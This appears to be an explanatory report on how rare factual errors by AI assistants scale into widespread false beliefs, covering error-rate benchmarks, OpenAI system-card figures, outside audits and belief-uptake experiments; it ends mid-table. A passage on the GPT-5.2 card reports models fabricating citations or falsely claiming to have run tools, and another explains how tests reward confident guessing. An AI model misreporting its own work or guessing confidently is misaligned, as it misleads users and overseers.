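# How small error rates in AI assistants can produce false beliefs across a population

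## From rare errors to widespread false beliefs: the basic calculation

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Google also puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links on its search page, so people can receive an assistant's answer without opening a chatbot. Most factual answers from these systems are correct, but more than a billion people use them, so even a small share of wrong answers comes to millions a day. Some people believe the wrong answers they read, and some act on them. Finding out how much harm results requires evidence beyond the number of wrong answers.

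### Why assistants state falsehoods fluently

An assistant runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the likely next word. Shao (2025) explains in *New sources of inaccuracy* that such a model has no awareness of accuracy that would stop it from producing a false sentence. A wrong date fits a sentence about a museum as well as the right one does, and it appears in the same confident tone. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination.

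*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both training and testing. Where a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical error makes some of its output false. Developers then judge models on tests that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it scores better on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a scoring rule that removes this incentive by subtracting points for each wrong answer. With a penalty of nine points, a guess with probability c of being right earns c − 9(1 − c) on average, which is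 positive only when c is above 90%.

Like the tests, human ratings encourage assistants to sound confident. Developers train assistants partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and those people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

Nobody has brought the error rate to zero, and it may be impossible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. As summarized, the proof sets no minimum error rate, so it does not rule out a model that errs once in a billion answers. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system "truthful" if it rarely states falsehoods.

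### Errors, lies and false beliefs

These mistakes are not necessarily lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI models, follows the usual definition, in which a liar states something he or she believes to be false and intends the listener to accept it. An error needs neither condition, so headlines that call these mistakes lies are wrong, or at least unproven. One example is Slashdot's *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour*, which relays a report from the technology site Ars Technica. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes work out from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, and can then tell dishonesty from incompetence. When they can't, honesty has no workable definition.

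The distinction matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the system, because a model that misstates a fact it has stored correctly needs a different remedy from one that never had the fact. It matters much less to the person reading the answer, since someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine is no better off if the mistake was innocent. The effect on the reader depends on whether the statement is false and whether they are likely to believe it.

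A false answer also doesn't produce a false belief unless the reader accepts it. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from April 2026, describes how Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview falsely replied that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but Punwasi saw a newspaper headline directly beneath it about the mystery surrounding that death. A different reader might have stopped at the first line and come away believing that Hogan was alive.

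Belief harm is the damage done when people come to hold false beliefs, including the damage from acting on them. The amount varies widely. A reader who learns the wrong opening year for a museum will usually lose nothing. In a more serious case cited by Shao, Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, with legal consequences for the airline.

### The formula

The chain from answers to harm has four links, and multiplying them gives the total:

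Harm = Σᵢ (Nᵢ × pᵢ × uᵢ × sᵢ)

The sign Σ means "add up", and the small i marks a type of question, such as sports trivia, tax rules or drug interactions. For each type:

- N is the number of answers that assistants give over some period, such as a year.
- p is the response-level error rate, the share of those answers that contain at least one false statement of a stated seriousness.
- u is belief uptake, the increase in the chance that a person holds a false belief because an assistant stated it. If 10% of readers would have held the belief anyway and 40% hold it after reading the answer, u is 0.3.
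- s is severity, the expected harm per false belief adopted, counting how long the belief lasts and what people do because of it.

The result depends on whether p counts errors by response or by claim. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an answer that gave the correct age at which the baseball player Dick Drago died but the wrong date of death. The whole answer is an error if p counts responses, but only half of it is if p counts claims. A long answer with thirty correct claims and one false one would also count as an error by response, though about 97% of its claims are accurate.

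Each factor also applies only to the cases that remain after the one before it. Uptake has to be measured among people who received false answers. A survey of general trust in assistants can't measure it, because false statements may be easier or harder to believe than true ones. Severity likewise applies only to people who adopted the belief. The formula leaves out the false beliefs that correct answers remove, and anyone judging whether assistants help on balance would have to count those separately.

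The calculation sums over question types because an average error rate can be badly misleading. The figures below are invented, and harm is in dollars for convenience.

| | Trivia | Medication |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (N) | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Error rate (p) | 10% | 1% |
| Uptake (u) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Severity (s) | $0.01 | $100 |
| Total harm | $500,000 | $5,000,000 |

Only about one answer in a hundred here concerns medication, and the assistant gets these wrong a tenth as often as trivia, yet medication errors cause ten times as much total harm. A developer who eliminated every trivia error would cut the overall error rate from 9.9% to about 0.01% but leave more than 90% of the harm.

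### How many answers

Companies publish user counts more readily than answer counts. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Pichai's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and that AI Mode, its conversational search, had more than one billion. Google had combined the two into a single search experience by July, according to Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The separate Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, according to company results reported in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These figures cannot be added together because many people use several of the products and a weekly count leaves out some people whom a monthly count would include.

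The best public figure for ChatGPT's N is older. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025 from more than 700 million weekly users, or about 3.6 messages a day per weekly user. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day. The true number may well be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If one reply in a thousand contained a serious falsehood, 4.3 billion messages would produce over four million such replies a day. But many messages ask for a poem, a translation or a piece of code and contain no factual question, so N has to be broken down by message type before it is used in the calculation.

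### The count of errors in Google's AI Overviews

The New York Times tried the first half of this calculation on Google's AI Overviews. It asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure their accuracy with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI. Oumi searched Google for each question in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Oumi's own AI system marked 85% of the answers correct in the first round and 91% in the second, so the number of wrong answers fell from roughly 650 to 390.

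The Times then applied the result to Google's volume of more than 5 trillion searches a year and estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour. Nine percent of that is 51 million, and ten percent is 57 million, the figure published by the technology news site TechSpot. The search volume, at least, is unlikely to be too high, since Google's search queries were growing in the third quarter of 2026 at their fastest yearly rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

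The multiplication is correct only if every search produces an AI Overview, and not every search does. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, started from the same search volume and a 9% error rate but assumed that Google shows an overview for half of all searches. Chandler therefore reported 225 billion wrong summaries a year, half the 450 billion that the Times's method gives.

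| Searches with an overview | Error rate | Wrong overviews a year | Wrong overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| All | 9% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| Half | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |

Chandler only assumed that overviews appear on 50% of searches. The estimate of "tens of millions an hour" would still hold at that level, and with a 9% error rate it would fail only if overviews appeared on fewer than about two in five searches. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) rightly calls the hourly figures difficult to pin down.

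### Google's reply

Google disputed the other input, the error rate. Company spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA itself contains incorrect information and does not reflect what people search for. Both complaints have some merit.

Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to another human annotator and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, and for others reputable sources gave conflicting answers. A 3% fault rate matters little when a model gets half the questions wrong, as the best models did in 2024, but it is a third of a measured error rate of 9%. If every faulty question had counted unfairly against Google, the real rate on this test would be nearer 6%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaner version of the benchmark built at Google, removed or corrected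 disputed answers and allowed a reasonable range for numerical ones, among other changes. Those steps alone raised an earlier Gemini model's score from 54.0 to 58.4 out of 100. Google has an interest in the matter, but OpenAI's own estimate also shows that some of the questions were faulty. Mistakes by Oumi's AI checker could also have raised or lowered the measured rate by an unknown amount.

The complaint about typical searches is harder to weigh. SimpleQA is a challenging prompt set because its annotators kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. The questions lean heavily toward obscure facts. Haas and colleagues counted 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Few people search for such things, and on everyday facts AI Overviews are probably right more than 91% of the time.

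But SimpleQA is also easier than ordinary searching in some respects. Every question has a single, indisputable answer that was available by the end of 2023 and does not change over time. These criteria exclude Punwasi's question about a recent death and a request for advice about a rash. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. The test also requires only short answers, and *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) showed across 16 models that a model can answer a question correctly in isolation and get the same fact wrong in a longer reply. So the error rate for real searches could be higher or lower than 9%. Google could resolve this by publishing an error rate for a random sample of searches. The figure it has published, that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time, is for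 the model without search.

### From wrong answers to harm

Even a perfect count of wrong overviews would cover only N and p, not how many people read and believed them. Some people scroll past the overview to a familiar website. Others doubt what they read, or find the correction a line further down, as Punwasi did. Chandler reports Pew Research Center figures showing that when a summary appeared, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. Few people therefore check the answer at its source, but this does not show that the rest believed it, since people who ignored the summary would not have clicked its links either.

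Checking the linked pages would not always have helped. The share of correct overviews that were "ungrounded", meaning the pages they linked to did not fully support them, rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Given the accuracy figures, this means that the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%, even though accuracy rose. Oumi rightly emphasizes this in its own account of the study, because a reader who cannot confirm true answers from the links has no good way to tell which answers are false.

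A rough calculation shows how much the missing factors matter. Suppose that half of searches show an overview, people read half of those, 5% of the ones they read are false, and a false one raises the reader's chance of forming a false belief by 20 percentage points. The first figure is Chandler's assumption, and the others are guesses. Together they give about 1.4 million new false beliefs an hour, one-fortieth of the 57 million in the headlines. That is still about 12.5 billion a year, or an average of five for each of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews. How alarming that is depends on what the false beliefs are about.

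To replace the guesses with measurements, researchers would need error rates from production traffic, meaning real conversations with released assistants, and experiments that test what people believe after reading a false answer. They would also need a baseline for what the same people would have believed had they used another source or none. The Decoder, another technology news site, points out that Oumi's analysis does not address whether ordinary search results would have served users any better. Severity is the least known of the four factors. A benchmark counts a wrong founding date for a Colombian town the same as a wrong dose, and the most damaging errors may be so rare that a test of 4,326 questions would include none.

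## How often assistants state falsehoods in ordinary use

Google has published no error rate for ordinary searches, but OpenAI has measured one for questions typical of ChatGPT use. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI's safety report on the GPT-5 models, reports that 4.8% of answers to these questions contained a major false claim. The answers came from gpt-5-thinking, a model that works through a problem before replying. On SimpleQA, a public test, the same model got 40% of the questions wrong without web access. On two other public tests, 1% or less of its claims were false. These figures can all be correct because each counts different things on different questions.

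### Claims, answers and conversations

An error rate can describe single claims, whole answers or whole conversations. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's claims are false and that each answer makes seven claims. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that an answer contains none is 0.99 multiplied by itself seven times, or 93.2%. About 7% of answers therefore contain at least one false claim. In general, for a claim-level error rate q and k claims per answer:

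Share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

At the same claim-level rate, an answer with thirty claims would contain at least one error 26% of the time. A developer could therefore lower the response-level rate by training a model to write shorter answers, without making any single claim more reliable.

In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same answer. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the career and the date of death wrong at once. One hundred answers with seven claims each contain 700 claims, of which seven are false at a rate of 1%. The share of answers containing an error is 1% if all seven false claims are in one answer, and 7% if each is in a different answer. The claim-level rate alone doesn't determine where in that range the share falls, and assuming that errors are independent puts it close to 7%.

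If 4.8% of answers contain a major false claim and errors are independent, 22% of five-answer conversations would contain at least one such claim. The true share is probably lower, since later answers often build on earlier ones and repeat their mistakes.

### ChatGPT's error rates in August 2025

OpenAI ran four models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. Two were new: gpt-5-thinking, which succeeded a model called o3, and the faster gpt-5-main, which succeeded GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the system card, gives these results:

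| Model | False claims | Answers with a major false claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

In the first two columns of figures, the claim-level rate includes both minor and major errors, while the response-level rate includes only major ones. This is why gpt-5-thinking can have nearly the same percentage in both columns even though it makes more than seven claims per answer.

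The error rate depends heavily on how serious an error must be to count. With 7.2 correct claims per answer and 4.5% of all claims false, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer, or roughly one false claim in every three answers. By the same calculation, o3 averaged slightly more than one false claim per answer. If gpt-5-thinking's errors were independent, 29% of its answers would contain at least one false claim, six times the share with a major one. So the p in the harm formula could be 4.8% or nearer 29% for the same model on the same questions. Anyone who uses the higher rate must also use a lower average severity s, because most of the added errors are minor.

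News reports about a launch tend to quote the best model's score, but most users get answers from a different model. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a system in which a fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions and a router sends harder ones to the reasoning model. The fast model's 11.6% therefore describes more of ChatGPT's answers at that time than the reasoning model's 4.8%. Smaller versions, which are not in the chart, took over once a user reached the usage limit.

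Multiplying the 11.6% rate by the 4.3 billion messages a day estimated earlier would not give a reliable count of seriously wrong answers, because OpenAI does not say what share of all messages the test prompts represent. The answers averaged six to eight correct claims each, which suggests that the sample leaned toward factual questions. The models in the table are also more than a year old.

### What the grader counts as an error

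Another language model, with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them for minor and major errors. To test this grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which is a reasonable ground for trusting it over them.

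Even so, disagreement over a quarter of the claims is a lot when the error rate is 4.5%. The grader rejected few of gpt-5-thinking's claims, so if the people judged a random sample of them, at least 20% of the sample must have been claims that the grader accepted and the people rejected. It seems more likely that the sample contained unusually many disputed claims. In that case, the 75% agreement rate is a poor guide to how the grader performs on ordinary claims.

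Small mistakes by a grader matter more as models improve. A grader that catches every false claim but also rejects 2% of the true ones would report an error rate of about 4.5% for a model whose real rate was 2.6%. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves because the same grader marked them all, though it may still misjudge one model's writing style more often than another's.

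### Different questions and access to the web

OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking on LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about particular objects or broad concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. The grader for these tests, o3, listed the claims in each answer, checked them on the web in batches of ten, and marked each as true, false or unsure. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking's claim-level hallucination rate is 1% or less on both tests, compared with 4.5% on the ChatGPT prompts.

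| Questions put to gpt-5-thinking | Web access | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | No | Wrong answers | 40% |
| Typical ChatGPT prompts | Yes | Answers with a major false claim | 4.8% |
| Typical ChatGPT prompts | Yes | False claims, minor or major | 4.5% |
| LongFact and FActScore | Yes | False claims | 1% or less |

Part of the difference may come from the subjects. Notable people usually have several good web pages about them, and a model that can browse will find those pages. When someone asks ChatGPT about a local by-law or a confusing letter from an insurer, there may be no such page to find.

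Web search also reduces errors on ChatGPT questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), the announcement of a model released that December, reports that search cut the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers with errors from 12.0% to 6.1%. The reduction was smaller for the previous model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, from 12.7% to 8.8%. The two models were almost equally accurate without search, so most of the newer model's advantage appeared only with search.

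According to the announcement, OpenAI ran the models at the maximum reasoning effort available, so people using ChatGPT on faster settings probably received wrong answers more often than these figures indicate.

### The GPT-5.2 figures

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers the same model and again uses prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 Thinking there as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Lyubimova, writing for the website Aigazine, gives these figures from the card:

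| Model | False claims | Answers with a major false claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

This is a secondary account, but OpenAI's announcement supports it. OpenAI reported that 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers were without errors, which matches the 8.8% here, and that GPT-5.2 had a 6.1% error rate, which is close to the 5.8% here. The match also suggests that "without errors" in the announcement means without major errors.

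The row for GPT-5 Thinking doesn't match OpenAI's earlier figures. In August, OpenAI reported error rates of 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers for the model of that name. By December, the rate for claims had fallen by three-quarters, while the rate for answers had risen by half. An improvement in the model could not easily produce both changes. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims. It also compares new models with the latest versions of old ones, which may differ from those it first tested. Whatever the cause, the numbers from the two cards are not comparable. A reader who compared August's 4.8% for GPT-5 with December's 5.8% for GPT-5.2 would conclude that GPT-5.2 was less accurate, although OpenAI's side-by-side test found the opposite.

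OpenAI also sorted the prompts by subject. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. If this is a rate per claim, as it was in OpenAI's August card, up to 7% of answers that make seven claims each could contain an error. The five areas don't include medicine, where errors can do some of the greatest harm.

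In the same card, OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real production traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Automated monitors read the model's reasoning and looked for behavior such as fabricating citations or claiming to have run a tool that it had not run. A false claim to be working in the background would count as deception even if the rest of the answer was correct, while an honest mistake about a tax deadline would not. The 1.6% is therefore a separate measure from the 5.8%, not a correction to it or a part of it.

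### From typical questions to difficult ones

OpenAI's later system cards moved away from reporting factual errors on typical questions. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has no hallucination section among its baseline safety evaluations. In July, OpenAI reported on hallucination again in the card for GPT-5.6, this time using conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI said it chose these conversations to capture cases especially prone to hallucination, and that they did not represent all production traffic.

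OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, measures factual errors on three sets of challenging prompts. These are prompts representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, conversations that users flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI states that the results do not reflect how common errors are in production. It reports that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets.

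A 60% reduction can't be used as p, because a fall from 50% to 20% is a 60% reduction and so is a fall from 5% to 2%. The previous model's results have the same problem. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts than GPT-5.3 Instant. If the prompts, grader and unit of error had all stayed the same, the two reductions together would leave about 19% of the original errors. That would be a large improvement, but the original error rate is unknown.

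OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures hallucinations only in conversations where users had flagged an error. It reports how often the model makes any error in these conversations and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second. OpenAI expects the error rates on these cases to be much higher than the true rates in production and warns against treating them as equivalent. Its October card for two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also has only one subsection on hallucinations, which covers cases flagged by users.

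OpenAI reasonably uses hard questions to detect whether one model is better than another. If two models both answer 95 out of 100 typical questions without a major error, the comparison depends on the few errors each one makes. Hard questions produce more errors, so they reveal a difference with fewer tests.

Flagged conversations can exaggerate progress because they were selected for the old models' failures. Suppose an old model and a new one each err on 5% of questions, but on different ones. On a set containing only the old model's failures, the new model would look far better despite having the same overall error rate. The size of this effect in OpenAI's results depends on how many of the flagged errors came from the model used for comparison.

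The more important drawback here is that users can flag only the errors they notice, so the set will tend to leave out the most persuasive falsehoods. A model could improve a lot at avoiding the mistakes users notice and only slightly at avoiding the ones they believe.

OpenAI still estimates production rates for some other problems by running new models on past conversations. It estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate OpenAI's harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. OpenAI used the same method to look for fabricated facts and called their overall rate very low, but warned that the model used to detect them had lower precision in this category. Fabrication here means a kind of misaligned behavior, so a low rate of it does not mean that honest mistakes are equally rare.

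### What a "hallucination rate" can mean

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, uses the term "hallucination rate" for something else again. Its AA-Omniscience test asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

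The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It excludes correct answers, so a model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%.

The SimpleQA results in OpenAI's GPT-5 card show how much a figure defined this way can differ from the share of answers that are wrong. The last column below is calculated from the others.

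| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong as a share of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |

The two small models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, answered about equally few questions correctly. When gpt-5-thinking-mini lacked an answer it usually said so, but o4-mini almost never did, and a person relying on it would have received nearly three times as many false answers. AA-Omniscience's rate captures that difference well, but it is less useful for comparing models that differ in how many questions they can answer correctly. The large model's rate of 89% is more than two and a half times that of gpt-5-thinking-mini, but its share of wrong answers is only about one and a half times as high, and it answered more than twice as many questions correctly.

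Multiplying such a rate by the number of messages people send would therefore give a meaningless total. The rate must first be multiplied by the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly. For gpt-5-thinking, 0.89 × 0.45 gives the 40% of questions it got wrong. Even this figure would apply only to the test's questions, which are much harder than most of what people ask and which the model must answer without searching the web.

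### Outside audits of news and health answers

Companies choose which of their own results to publish, so audits by outsiders are a useful check. One of the largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. They assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages on criteria including accuracy, sourcing and context.

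The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This headline figure is not an error rate in the sense used here, because it includes sourcing problems, and an answer can cite the wrong article and still be true. Sourcing problems were the most common kind. They were serious in 31% of answers, for instance because a citation was missing or did not support the claim. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. The figure closest to p is the 20% of answers with major accuracy problems, which included invented details and outdated information.

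Twenty percent is far above the hallucination rate OpenAI reported two months later for GPT-5.2 Thinking on current events, which was below 1%. The choice of unit explains some of the gap, because 7% of answers could contain a false claim even if only 1% of claims are false. The journalists also collected their answers before GPT-5 was released, from versions that ordinary consumers could use, while OpenAI tested a newer reasoning model. Journalists may hold an answer about their own country's politics to a stricter standard than an automated grader does. Public broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in the outcome, as OpenAI does. Separating these causes would require both sets of graders to assess the same answers.

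Health answers are also harder to audit because an answer can be dangerous without containing a false statement. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos and colleagues (2025) put 222 requests for medical advice to four chatbots, and physicians evaluated the 888 responses. The physicians judged from 21.6% (Anthropic's Claude) to 43.2% (Meta's Llama) of a chatbot's responses problematic, and from 5% (Claude) to 13% (Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o) unsafe. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates are a poor guide to the answers people get today. The gap between the "problematic" and "unsafe" rates will probably stay useful for longer, because it shows how much an error rate for health answers depends on how harmful an answer must be to count.

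HealthBench, OpenAI's health test, does not measure how often assistants state falsehoods. It contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own list of criteria for a good response. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100, but responses can lose points for omissions as well as errors, so a short answer that is entirely true could score badly because it leaves out something useful. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. A long answer could still score well despite a dangerous mistake about a dose.

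## How often people believe a false answer

Readers reject some false answers and already believed others, so assistants create fewer false beliefs than they give false answers. Belief uptake, the u in the harm formula, corrects for both. For any particular falsehood:

u = share who believe it after an assistant states it − share of comparable people who believe it without having seen the answer

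In experiments, this difference ranges from about 10 to 50 percentage points. It seems to depend mostly on how much people already know and whether anything alerts them to the mistake.

### Why agreement overstates uptake

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and let some of them consult a chatbot secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. But Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account from the researchers' own business school, reports that accuracy was only 15 percentage points lower than among people with no chatbot. Both figures can be right because the problems came from a test whose questions invite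 a quick, wrong answer. Most people who followed the chatbot's wrong answers would probably have made an error without it.

The 15-point drop in accuracy may still understate the effect on people who read a wrong answer. Participants could ignore the chatbot, and Futurism reports only that over half used it. If the 15 points are an average over everyone who had access, the effect on those who used it could be nearly 30 points. The drop also excludes people who replaced one wrong answer with another. If an assistant convinced someone that a museum opened in 1935, when they had wrongly believed it opened in 1920, they would have a new false belief but their accuracy would be unchanged.

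The two groups must also be alike, so in practice researchers have to assign people at random. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans 40 political headlines and let some participants choose whether to open a fact-check by ChatGPT. Among false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false, people believed those they had checked about 29 percentage points more often than those they had not. The likely reason is that people opened fact-checks for headlines they already found believable, or that those who opened many were more trusting to begin with, since reading that a headline is false is unlikely to make anyone believe it. DeVerna and colleagues rightly warn that this comparison cannot show cause and effect.

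*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines "false trust" as the proportion of wrong answers among the answers that users judge correct. This is easy to confuse with uptake, but it differs because it depends on the assistant's error rate. For users who accept every answer, false trust is 50% if the assistant errs half the time and 1% if it errs once in a hundred answers, even though they are equally credulous in both cases. Using false trust as u would therefore count the error rate twice.

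### Wrong answers to questions people cannot answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the experiments that come closest to testing an ordinary AI mistake. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were each asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, which got such questions wrong almost every time because online text rarely mentions these details. After the first experiment, the researchers prepared wrong answers in advance so that technical failures could not affect the result. They did not set the model up to persuade anyone.

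When no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with AI declined between 1% and 6%. People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, and both increased their number of wrong answers. The table gives the share of questions answered wrongly in two of the experiments, which is 100% minus the correct and declined shares. "Money at stake" means participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

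| Experiment | Wrong without AI | Wrong with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 55% | 89% | 34 points |
| Study 2, money at stake | 46% | 81% | 35 points |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 40% | 87% | 47 points |
| Study 3, money at stake | 32% | 76% | 44 points |

This calculation treats the correct share as a share of all questions. If it is a share of only the questions people answered, the differences shrink to between 28 and 38 points. On the other hand, some people with AI must have replaced their own wrong guess with the model's wrong answer, which the table doesn't show because it counts all wrong answers together.

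Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence, and the ratings suggest that many believed the answers they entered. With no money at stake, when a person might enter the AI's suggestion without being convinced, average confidence was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without it. With money at stake, the gap narrowed from 46 points to 36, which is still large.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, like an AI Overview. People declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw the AI's answer and 35% without it. Evidently, people accept an assistant's answers even when they haven't chosen to consult it.

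These results come from people who knew almost nothing they could check the answer against. DeVerna and colleagues, by contrast, used political news headlines, a subject on which people already have opinions and some memory of recent events. In the main comparison, one group saw ChatGPT's fact-check beneath every headline and a control group saw only the headlines. ChatGPT wrongly called four of the 20 true headlines false. Belief in those four was about 13 points lower among people who saw the fact-checks (95% confidence interval 7 to 19 points). The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, but the 13-point difference measures how people respond to a wrong verdict rather than how often the model gives one. People's trust in ChatGPT may have changed since then.

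### Repeated conversations with an unreliable assistant

People usually return to the same assistant, so they could learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

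In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, every assistant argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched answers. Experiment 1 had 123 participants, Experiment 2 had 128 and Experiment 3 had 420, all psychology undergraduates at an American university.

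| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | About 40% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | About 40% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% | About 3% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% | About 3% |

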